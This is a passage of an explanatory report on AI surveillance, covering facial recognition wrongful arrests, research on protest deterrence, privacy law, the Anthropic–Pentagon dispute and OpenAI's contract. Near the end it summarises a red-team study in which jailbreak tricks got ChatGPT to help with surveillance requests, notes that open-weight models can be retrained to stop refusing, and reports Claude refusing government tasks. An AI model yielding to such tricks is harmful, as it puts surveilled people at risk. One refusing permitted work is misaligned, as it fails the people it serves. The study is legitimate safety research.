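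In spring 2025 a woman used a fake ID to commit fraud at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo on the ID through Clearview, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee. A fake ID can carry anybody's photo, so even a correct match would not have proved that the person in the photo was the woman at the bank. Lipps says in her complaint that the woman on the banks' video had a different build, face and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

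Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his officers then took further steps that did not involve AI. Nobody from his department contacted Lipps, according to PPC Land. A prosecutor charged her, a judge signed the warrant on 1 July, and officers arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July. She spent over three months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. She was then moved to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

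The mistake came to light slowly, according to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026). Lipps entered the county jail on 30 October, but Fargo police say they did not know she was in custody until 5 December. A detective first interviewed her on 19 December, 158 days after her arrest. Her bank records put her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car. She claims six months of detention in her lawsuit, though the dates add up to a little over five.

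Zibolski has admitted "investigative errors" and said police should not have used the face recognition tool, but he has defended the process because a prosecutor and a judge reviewed the case. His interim successor told A&E Crime + Investigation that the department has since adopted a formal face recognition policy. The city denies Lipps's claims and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

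The harm from a wrongful arrest can continue after release. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a 38-year-old man, "Nick", whose wrongful arrest cost him $45,000. A court separated him from his daughter, and a police report remained after a judge had ordered its removal.

The ACLU has the best count of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. It had documented at least 15 in the United States by June 2026, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over a dozen. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because defendants don't always learn that a face search led police to them, and some innocent people plead guilty to get out of jail. Nobody can calculate an error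 rate from the count, because there is no national record of how many arrests began with a face search.

### Why a human check often fails

Police and vendors usually answer worries about errors by promising that a person will review each match. Lipps's case went through a detective, a prosecutor and a judge, and none of them caught the error. One reason such reviews fail is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it.

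Facial recognition software may have led Florida police to arrest the wrong man in 2024. They accused Robert Dillon, a crabber, of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's some 300 miles from his home, after the software returned him as a "93 percent match" (Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*). That score measures how similar the two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same man. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who sought the warrant knew of a plate-reader search indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county, but left it out of the application. The sheriff's office that provided the face search also blames the officer, saying that a match alone is never probable cause (Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames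 user error for wrongful arrest*).

Detectives ignored contrary evidence before they had computers, so a single case can't show how much the software contributed. Experiments are more informative. In 2015 David White and colleagues asked people to find a target in lists of similar faces selected by a passport office's software. Participants got more than half of the adult faces wrong, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. In a 2020 experiment by John Howard and colleagues, people were more likely to judge that two faces belonged to the same person if they first learned that an algorithm had done so.

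Witness identification is also a weak safeguard. Detroit police ran a face search on petrol station video, then put Porcha Woodruff's photo in a line-up, where the victim of a carjacking picked her out. The software had chosen Woodruff because she looked like the woman in the video, so the victim was largely repeating its comparison. The ACLU (2024) argued in a court brief that an identification like this is inherently suggestive. Two pieces of evidence that depend on the same resemblance should not count as independent. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that a judge dismissed Woodruff's suit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Under Meredith's ruling, too, a detective might be able to corroborate a bad match with a line-up that adds very little evidence.

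Human review can work if the reviewer is skilled and reaches a judgement before seeing the computer's. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. Evidence unrelated to appearance is better still. Lipps's bank records settled a question that another look at her photo could not have settled, and a detective could have asked for them before requesting a warrant.

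### When the match is right

More accurate software would have kept Osorio and Lipps out of jail. It would also correctly identify the nurse and everyone else at the protest from forty seconds of video in the square. The phone record that put Ms. T on the Aksu list was also accurate, as far as anyone can tell.

Fewer errors also make surveillance cheaper. If software raised a tenth as many false alerts as VESSI's, the staff needed to dismiss them across 100 million cameras would fall from about 307,000 to about 31,000 for each type of event. The government could use the money it saved to watch for nine more types of event.

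## Does being watched change what people do?

Suppose the nurse stays at home on the day of the next protest against deportations. Surveillance may have deterred her because she expects the cameras to identify her and a penalty to follow, such as a fine or the loss of her job. Or she may have censored herself, even though nobody has threatened her, because she doesn't know who has the footage from the square or what they might do with it. Or police may have detained the organiser the night before, leaving no protest to join. In that case the nurse may be as willing to protest as ever, and may not know that anyone was watching.

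Police can stop a protest with very few arrests if they detain organisers early. Suppose one of ten friends would protest alone, a second would join one other person, a third would join two, and so on. All ten go if nobody interferes. But if police detain the friend who would have gone alone, the other nine stay home, even though they haven't changed their minds. Political scientists call this preventive repression. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) uses game theory to argue that digital technology may strengthen authoritarian rule in this way, even though it also helps opponents to organise.

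### Good weather for a protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether police AI reduces unrest in China. They collected 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with local security agencies' purchasing records. Unrest led police to buy more face recognition technology. When unrest in a prefecture (a region of several counties) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary), contracts for the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

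Because police buy AI where they have had trouble, a simple comparison of places could make AI look like a cause of unrest. The researchers got round this by using the weather, which affects protests and which police can't control. From 18 weather measures and their combinations, a statistical procedure picked out those that predicted unrest in one place on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers then asked whether the same favourable weather led to less unrest where police already had more AI. Their main estimate is roughly

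$$\text{unrest} = 0.92\,W - 0.23\,(W \times A) - 0.008\,A + \text{other factors}$$

Where police have bought an average amount of face recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.92. Where they have bought one standard deviation more than average, the same change in weather raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The margin of error on that reduction runs from almost nothing to about a half. When the researchers measured face recognition and cameras together, the reduction was more than half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

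To test whether well-run places buy more technology and also have calmer residents, the researchers looked at face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security agencies. They found no such effect from these purchases. This makes it more likely that police use of the software matters, though police who buy it may also change their tactics in ways that the contracts don't record.

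The study shows that AI reduces surges of unrest, but it is weaker evidence about the total amount. In average weather, an extra standard deviation of AI goes with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. The true effect could be larger, because police buy AI in troubled places, which could hide some of the reduction. Beraja and colleagues also caution that they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

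Newer work suggests why cameras alone did so little. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone were associated with fewer protests only within 200 metres, in the most heavily watched places, and some of those protests may have moved a street or two away. The pattern fits better with police identifying people and stopping them early than with people obeying because they see a camera, which should have reduced protests overall in cities full of cameras. This is still a correlation, and people may fear face recognition more than ordinary cameras.

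### Arresting a few instead of pleasing many

An authoritarian government often can't tell its determined opponents from people who are merely annoyed, because both have reason to hide their views. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that the government therefore pays for things everyone values, such as welfare, to give moderately unhappy people less reason to join a protest. Once surveillance can identify the likely organisers, arresting them is cheaper than this spending.

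Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance programme that reached different counties at different times. The first phase built population databases and tracked identity cards at places such as hotels and railway stations. Counties that completed it early then increased their security spending by 3.6% to 11.6% more than other counties, depending on the statistical method. In one comparison, they spent about 29 million yuan more a year on security than they otherwise would have, and about 31 million less on welfare. Welfare spending still rose in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere.

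The second phase put street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Each of these counties detained about 0.1 more political activists a year than it would have without the cameras, a large increase given that the average was 0.13. Across all 660, that is about 63 extra detentions a year in a country of 1.4 billion people. Xu's data come from lists compiled by human rights groups, which miss cases, so the real number is probably higher. Even 63 could matter a great deal if the people detained are the ones who would have started protests.

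The difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, which would mean surveillance had worked so well that the state needed fewer arrests, or that people may have learned to hide, which would mean it had stopped working. Xu can't tell which from the data.

Somebody also has to act on what the cameras find. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on 51,611 Chinese government contracts. Some cities track their neighbourhood workers by GPS and make them upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. Cities that did this had fewer protests, so part of the effect of surveillance may come from monitoring these workers.

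### Wikipedia after Snowden

Democracies rarely detain protest organisers in advance, so most research there concerns self-censorship. In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer called the assumptions behind chilling effects "most likely unprovable", according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Researchers got a chance to test them in June 2013, when newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked about US internet surveillance.

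Penney (2016) examined 81 million views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs, between January 2012 and August 2014. The study fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them. Views dropped by over 30%. Without the article on Hamas, which was heavily read during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25%.

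Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month, so much of this drop had nothing to do with terrorism. Articles about domestic security agencies are a closer comparison, because they probably attract similar readers but give them less reason to worry. Views of the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles fell by 26%, and views of the security articles by 19%. Correcting for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's changes these falls to 25% and 7%. Relative to the security articles, the terrorism articles therefore lost about 9% of their views without the correction (0.74/0.81 = 0.91) and 19% with it (0.75/0.93 = 0.81).

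The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This shift could make any article seem to lose readers, but it should have affected the security articles too, and they showed no lasting decline. It is less clear whether the chill lasted. When the Hamas article is excluded, views of the terrorism articles kept falling until the data ended, 14 months after the leaks, but when it is included, the trend did not change significantly.

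### Reminding people that someone is watching

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of other news events. Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran a long-term online experiment with a representative sample, followed by focus groups. They found that surveillance through people's digital data led participants to censor themselves, which they call a "subtle relinquishing of autonomy". Women, older people and less educated people reported feeling less comfortable overall, but the researchers found no evidence that surveillance affected them more. In a paper on self-censorship in Kazakhstan, Karpa (2026) argues that researchers have mostly assumed, rather than demonstrated, how people respond to feeling watched.

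An online experiment can't show whether anyone would stay away from a protest. But even a small effect could matter, because people wait for others to go first. If the third of the ten friends stays at home, only two go. In a larger crowd, where many people would go if two others did, somebody else would take the third friend's place and the effect would disappear.

Surveillance may also make some people feel safer. In *An end to privacy*, Loucaides cites a survey in which 59% of British adults supported police use of face recognition in public places. If cameras made attacks less likely, surveillance could even encourage some people who fear violence to speak more freely. AEI's *Fear of Speaking Out Online* describes an August 2025 survey in which 65% of Americans said they were afraid to speak freely. Fear of violence was the most common reason, at 42%, while 27% said they feared government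 punishment for certain actions.

Surveillance can affect even people who approve of it. Reason (2016) reports an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University on willingness to comment online. People who thought surveillance was necessary were less likely to comment even when they believed that most others agreed with them.

There is much less evidence about face recognition at protests. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found limited research on how new surveillance technology affects activists. In late 2022 Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked Americans about an imaginary government system that would combine face recognition with official databases, and told some of them that it could identify people at an unauthorised protest. In *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, Karpa compares that system with ICE's face scanning, but the survey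 measured support for the system, not whether it would keep people away from protests.

Campaigners and scholars have made stronger claims. Big Brother Watch's *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026) predicted that scanning faces at British protests on 16 May would put many people off attending. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects of Trump’s War on Free Speech Extend Far Beyond Campus* (2026) summarises an essay in which Penney and Schneier argue that young Americans who dislike Trump are staying away from protests out of fear. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with data on who stayed at home or why.

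### Would AI make the chill stronger?

Penney and Schneier (2026) argue in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* that AI surveillance would change what people do. They name four things that increase chilling effects: surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority. They argue that AI will combine all four and apply them continuously. One of their examples is Lao Duan, a Chinese man who could not repay his loans. When a camera in Beijing recognised him, a billboard displayed his face, name and identity number and labelled him untrustworthy. This combined a camera, a personal message and official power. Penney and Schneier say the effects add up, so each added mechanism makes people more cautious.

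The evidence is strongest for surveillance on its own, and most of it comes from studies that didn't involve AI. The same results also reflect uncertainty, because Wikipedia readers couldn't know whether anyone had noticed them, and none of these studies measured the effect of uncertainty separately. Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017) describes a survey in which Penney asked more than 1,200 US adults about several hypothetical online threats. Respondents expected to say and do less online, but expectations are weaker evidence than behaviour. The essay doesn't test the four mechanisms together.

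A test would have to vary the mechanisms separately and together. Suppose a reminder of surveillance silences three people in a hundred, and a personal warning also silences three. Using both would silence six if they are different people, but only three if the same cautious people react to each. The total could also be more than six, because a warning is more frightening from someone who has clearly been watching.

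Penney and Schneier's largest claim is that social progress "becomes impossible" if surveillance deters people from experimenting with things that the law or public opinion still opposes. They argue that same-sex relationships and cannabis became accepted because people were able to experiment in this way. The history does not support quite so strong a conclusion, because the FBI watched gay organisations in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s and the movement still grew. But the FBI could not identify every customer in every gay bar, and cameras with face recognition might be able to. The history is therefore a better argument against identifying everyone than against surveillance in general.

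### People who protest anyway

Some people protest even though they are sure the state is watching. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) reports interviews with Ugandans who oppose a crude oil pipeline, all of whom assumed they were under extensive surveillance. One had changed phones three times after hearing strange noises on the line, which are weak evidence of tapping, but also suspected it because the government often learned of the protesters' plans and interrupted them. The interviews show that fear doesn't always stop committed activists. They can't show how many others gave up, because the researchers interviewed people who had protested.

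Surveillance can also provoke resistance. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* finds that each additional secret police officer in a community was associated with a 0.09 standard deviation increase in protest, based on secret police records from communist Poland between 1945 and 1989. Krakowski (2022) argues that surveillance can also drive people to protest in authoritarian states today.

A camera may cause less anger than an officer who questions the neighbours. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020), Xu tested this on more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to take part in civic activities, because they feared the state would single them out. Digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in other people and their view of the government. If that holds outside universities, a government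 that replaces informers with software could maintain much of the fear with somewhat less backlash.

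## What do laws and AI companies' contracts forbid?

If software angers people less than informers do, public anger will limit its use less, and people will depend more on the law. The most important legal limit in the United States is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge should grant only if the police show probable cause and describe what they want to search. Much of US surveillance law therefore depends on what counts as a search.

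### Demanding location data and buying it

Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect information people give to a company, such as their bank records or the phone numbers they dial. The Supreme Court refused to extend this doctrine to phone locations in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained months of one man's location records from phone companies, which log the cell towers each phone connects to. The Court held that obtaining even seven days of these records was a search. People carry their phones everywhere and the companies keep records on every customer, so police can look back at the movements of someone nobody suspected at the time.

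The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, witnesses and video suggested that he had been talking on a phone. Police got a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a crime. Google first supplied the locations, without names, of phones within 150 metres of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Officers shortened the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones. Officers shortened it again, and Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

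Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. Google's records were more revealing than the phone companies' records in *Carpenter*. Google's located a phone to within about 20 metres, an average of 720 times a day, while the phone companies' located it to within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile, about 101 times a day. The government argued that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. The majority replied that even a short record can reveal private associations, and that people don't give up their rights by using the ordinary features of a phone.

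The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant itself was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says it is still unclear whether police can draft a valid geofence warrant. It also predicts that Chatrie will gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one.

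Google had already ended this practice. It received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020, but since July 2025 it has stored Location History on users' own devices and can no longer answer such warrants. Many other apps still send people's locations to a company. Police will now normally need a warrant to make the maker of the nurse's weather app reveal where her phone was on Thursday, but a federal agency that buys the same records from a data broker will probably not seek one.

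Federal agencies maintain that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to produce records, according to Just Security. Buying data involves no compulsion, and advertisers can buy the same data. The wording of *Chatrie* gives the agencies some support, because the majority wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information". But the majority's reasons concern how much location data reveals and how little real choice people have about producing it, and those reasons apply just as strongly when police buy the data. Neither case involved a purchase, so whether *Carpenter* covers purchases remains open.

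The military has bought data on a large scale. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency has also received phone location data, some of it from people in the United States.

These rulings offer little protection against cameras. The Court in *Carpenter* expressly declined to question ordinary security cameras, so police can usually look at the footage of the nurse in the square without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment does limit what police do with a match, as in the Osorio ruling on arrests, but that limit applies only after the software has run a search on her face.

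### Bills, memoranda and matching agreements

Congress could settle whether federal agencies may buy sensitive data without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop them from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House of Representatives in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending. Montana passed the first state law against such purchases in 2025, but it can't bind federal agencies such as the FBI or ICE.

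Intelligence agencies have had their own policy on commercially available information since 2024. It provides for extra protection of "sensitive" data, but each agency decides which data is sensitive and which protections to apply. Just Security notes that the policy doesn't list location data as sensitive. One possible protection is to delete the details that identify Americans. This was always imperfect, and it protects people less now that an LLM can sometimes identify them from the remaining details.

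On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum requires agencies to use AI consistently with civil liberties and privacy law, but gives no details on how to do so. A policy framework with safeguards was due in September 2026. Because the memorandum itself mostly repeats existing legal requirements, it does not limit purchases that the agencies consider lawful.

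The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that the government already holds, and Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. For example, before two agencies match their files to check who is entitled to a benefit, they must sign an agreement that states the purpose and the records involved. A board in each agency must approve the agreement, and the agencies must notify the public. Officials normally can't cut off someone's benefits because of a match until they have checked it independently and given the person a chance to contest it.

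A rule like that would catch many of the mistakes matching software makes. But the matching rules mainly cover benefits and federal employees, and they exempt several kinds of law enforcement and intelligence work. The Privacy Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does little for most of the people ICE is looking for. A citizen whose record an agency misuses can win damages only if the violation was intentional or wilful. Since a 2012 Supreme Court ruling, she has also had to prove that she lost money.

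Other laws can override the protection that remains. An immigration statute requires agencies to share what they know about the identity and location of foreigners. In December 2025, a federal judge in California let ICE receive basic details from Medicaid, including the addresses that a tool like ELITE needs, but not medical records.

### Live face recognition in Europe, Britain and San Francisco

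None of these federal rules was written for face recognition in the street. The European Union has banned most police use of it, Britain regulates it through general law and police policy, and San Francisco forbids its police to use it.

| Place | Basic rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Police may not use live face recognition in public places, with exceptions | Searches of recorded video, and national security work |
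| Britain | Police may use it if they follow a clear policy and general privacy, data and equality law | Police forces choose the places and the watchlists |
| San Francisco | City departments, including the police, may not use face recognition | Federal agents and private businesses |

The EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025. A member state can pass a law that allows it for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or finding suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority has to approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The Met's cameras in London could hardly operate under these rules, because police use them to look for thousands of people at once and usually choose the sites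 based on crime rates.

The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded video, which have looser rules. The act treats a search as live if it happens without "significant delay", but doesn't say how long that is. This distinction mattered in 2025, when Hungary allowed police to use face recognition for petty offences, including attending a banned Pride march. Campaigners argued that this broke EU law. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly police search the pictures, though marchers may fear a fine just as much if it arrives a week later.

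Enforcement is weakest against the state. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities. Even fines on companies don't always work. Under older data protection law, regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview a total of about €90 million for copying people's photos, but have struggled to collect the money.

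British courts have enforced limits on the police, though not very strict ones. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. A challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy failed in April 2026 because that policy was more specific. A police force can therefore satisfy the courts with a clear policy, even one that allows cameras across much of a city. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

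San Francisco's ban, passed in 2019, is simpler and stricter. But The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's officers had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them, none of which produced a match. The city also can't stop an ICE agent from using Mobile Fortify there. People who object to federal scanning have to go to federal court, as plaintiffs have done in Illinois and Maine.

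### Anthropic's refusal

AI companies can forbid uses that the law allows. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

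The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

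Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that the law had not caught up with AI, and gave the purchase of Americans' movements and browsing records as an example, but he did not argue that all such surveillance is illegal. He also pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

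The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Congress had created the designation for use against adversaries who might sabotage or spy on national security systems, and Amodei wrote that no American company had ever received it.

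The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, and that Anthropic would sue. Also on 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

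The Pentagon had argued that it needed no contractual ban because law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. It also argued that a supplier should not set military policy, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. The Pentagon has a good case on the second point, because voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive, and a commander can't negotiate with a supplier in the middle of an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception.

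The claim that the law already bars such surveillance is less convincing, because it depends on what counts as surveillance. If the law and Anthropic's terms forbade the same things, the terms would hardly have restricted the Pentagon any further. They would matter if the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse the purchased location records of millions of Americans, which it considers lawful. The Pentagon's objection to the terms doesn't prove that it planned to do so, since it may have objected only to letting a company decide which uses were forbidden.

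Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. For instance, an analyst who asks a model to investigate a foreign company could receive profiles of the company's American customers.

### One ruling for each side

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes, as Parloff explains in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin (2026) suspended the government's measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

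Her final ruling on 27 August went mostly in Anthropic's favour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the court found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.

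The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably when it excluded a supplier for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The majority thought the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal, not to the company's opinions on AI safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

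The judges also drew different conclusions from Claude's past refusals to do government work. The main example in the California case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign of malice. The Washington majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and worried that an "overly constrained" model could fail during an operation. That worry is reasonable for refusals trained into a model, but much less so for a contract clause, which can't stop software from running.

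Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems under the designation that the Washington court upheld. The California ruling blocks agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban, and blocks Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) notes that the California ruling leaves open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. Neither case was about whether the Pentagon may lawfully use AI to analyse purchased records of millions of Americans.

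On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The outcome matters to other suppliers because a company is less likely to insist on a ban on surveillance if refusing to drop it could cost billions of dollars.

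### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists mass domestic surveillance as one of three uses the company rules out. The original contract allowed "all lawful purposes" but barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Under that wording, the Pentagon could argue that monitoring was constrained if it followed any rules at all, or that records anyone could buy were not private.

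On 2 March, OpenAI announced stronger contract language that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" and expressly includes the purchase or use of commercial data. The clause is stricter on purchases than the law as federal agencies interpret it. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

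Critics objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Suppose an analyst has bought the location records of 50 million phones and asks a model which phones have been to a foreign embassy. The model may examine the records of millions of Americans, but the analyst can say that the search was for foreign spies and that the Americans' records were included by accident. Just Security points out that the government similarly doesn't count foreign intelligence programmes as mass domestic surveillance, although they collect Americans' communications without a warrant.

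It is reasonable for the contract to mention intent, because almost every large dataset includes Americans, and without such a word, one stray record could put the Pentagon in breach. But a contract could excuse accidents without permitting everything that follows from them, for example by requiring analysts to delete Americans' records when they find them, or by forbidding searches of datasets that mostly concern Americans. The published language does neither. The clause also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could argue that the clause forbids little that the law allows.

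Enforcement may matter more than the contract's wording. Anthropic's limit existed only in its contract, and the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud with its own safety software, involves staff with security clearance, and says it can independently verify that the Pentagon respects its limits. It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms. The contract also refers to surveillance law as it stood at signing, which OpenAI says will protect the limits if the law is later relaxed.

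OpenAI's arrangement is therefore easier to enforce, at least in principle. Its software should detect a request to track a named American, but it could easily miss many ordinary-looking questions that together produce a profile of the same person. Closer monitoring would catch more, but it would also give a private company more knowledge of classified work and more power to interrupt it, which is what the Pentagon objected to. The public can't judge how well the checks work because the work is classified and OpenAI has published only parts of the contract.

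By May 2026 the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon therefore still had capable models despite Anthropic's refusal.

### What refusals and limits can achieve

Companies can also train their models to refuse requests. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested how often the public version of ChatGPT refuses by giving it 110 surveillance-related requests, with the final tests in May 2026. Half were plain requests, and half used known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. Adding a standard piece of text to the plain requests it had declined got help with eight more. It also helped with 40 of the 55 requests that used tricks. It was most likely to help plan equipment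 and large combined systems, and least likely to help with disinformation and censorship.

These rates apply to requests that Hussain wrote to explore what the system would produce, not to what people usually ask. Hussain ran most of the requests only once. Some described ordinary technical work, such as planning a camera network, which a security company could legally do for a shopping centre. A model often can't distinguish a photographer who wants face-matching software to sort wedding pictures from an official who wants it to sort pictures of a protest. Hussain also didn't test whether the answers would have helped a skilled engineer do anything new. The study is good evidence that refusals are an unreliable barrier in a consumer product, but it provides little evidence about the special versions that governments use.

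A company that runs its own model can also stop misuse by banning accounts. Hussain describes how, in February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts linked to China after their users had asked ChatGPT to help fix a tool for monitoring social media for human rights protests. OpenAI could do this only because the requests passed through its systems.

If an agency downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer cannot see the agency's requests or cut off its access. Engineers can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, at a small fraction of the cost of building one. The developer's licence may forbid surveillance, but the developer will probably never learn that an agency has broken it. The systems in ForeSea and VESSI used small open-weight models.

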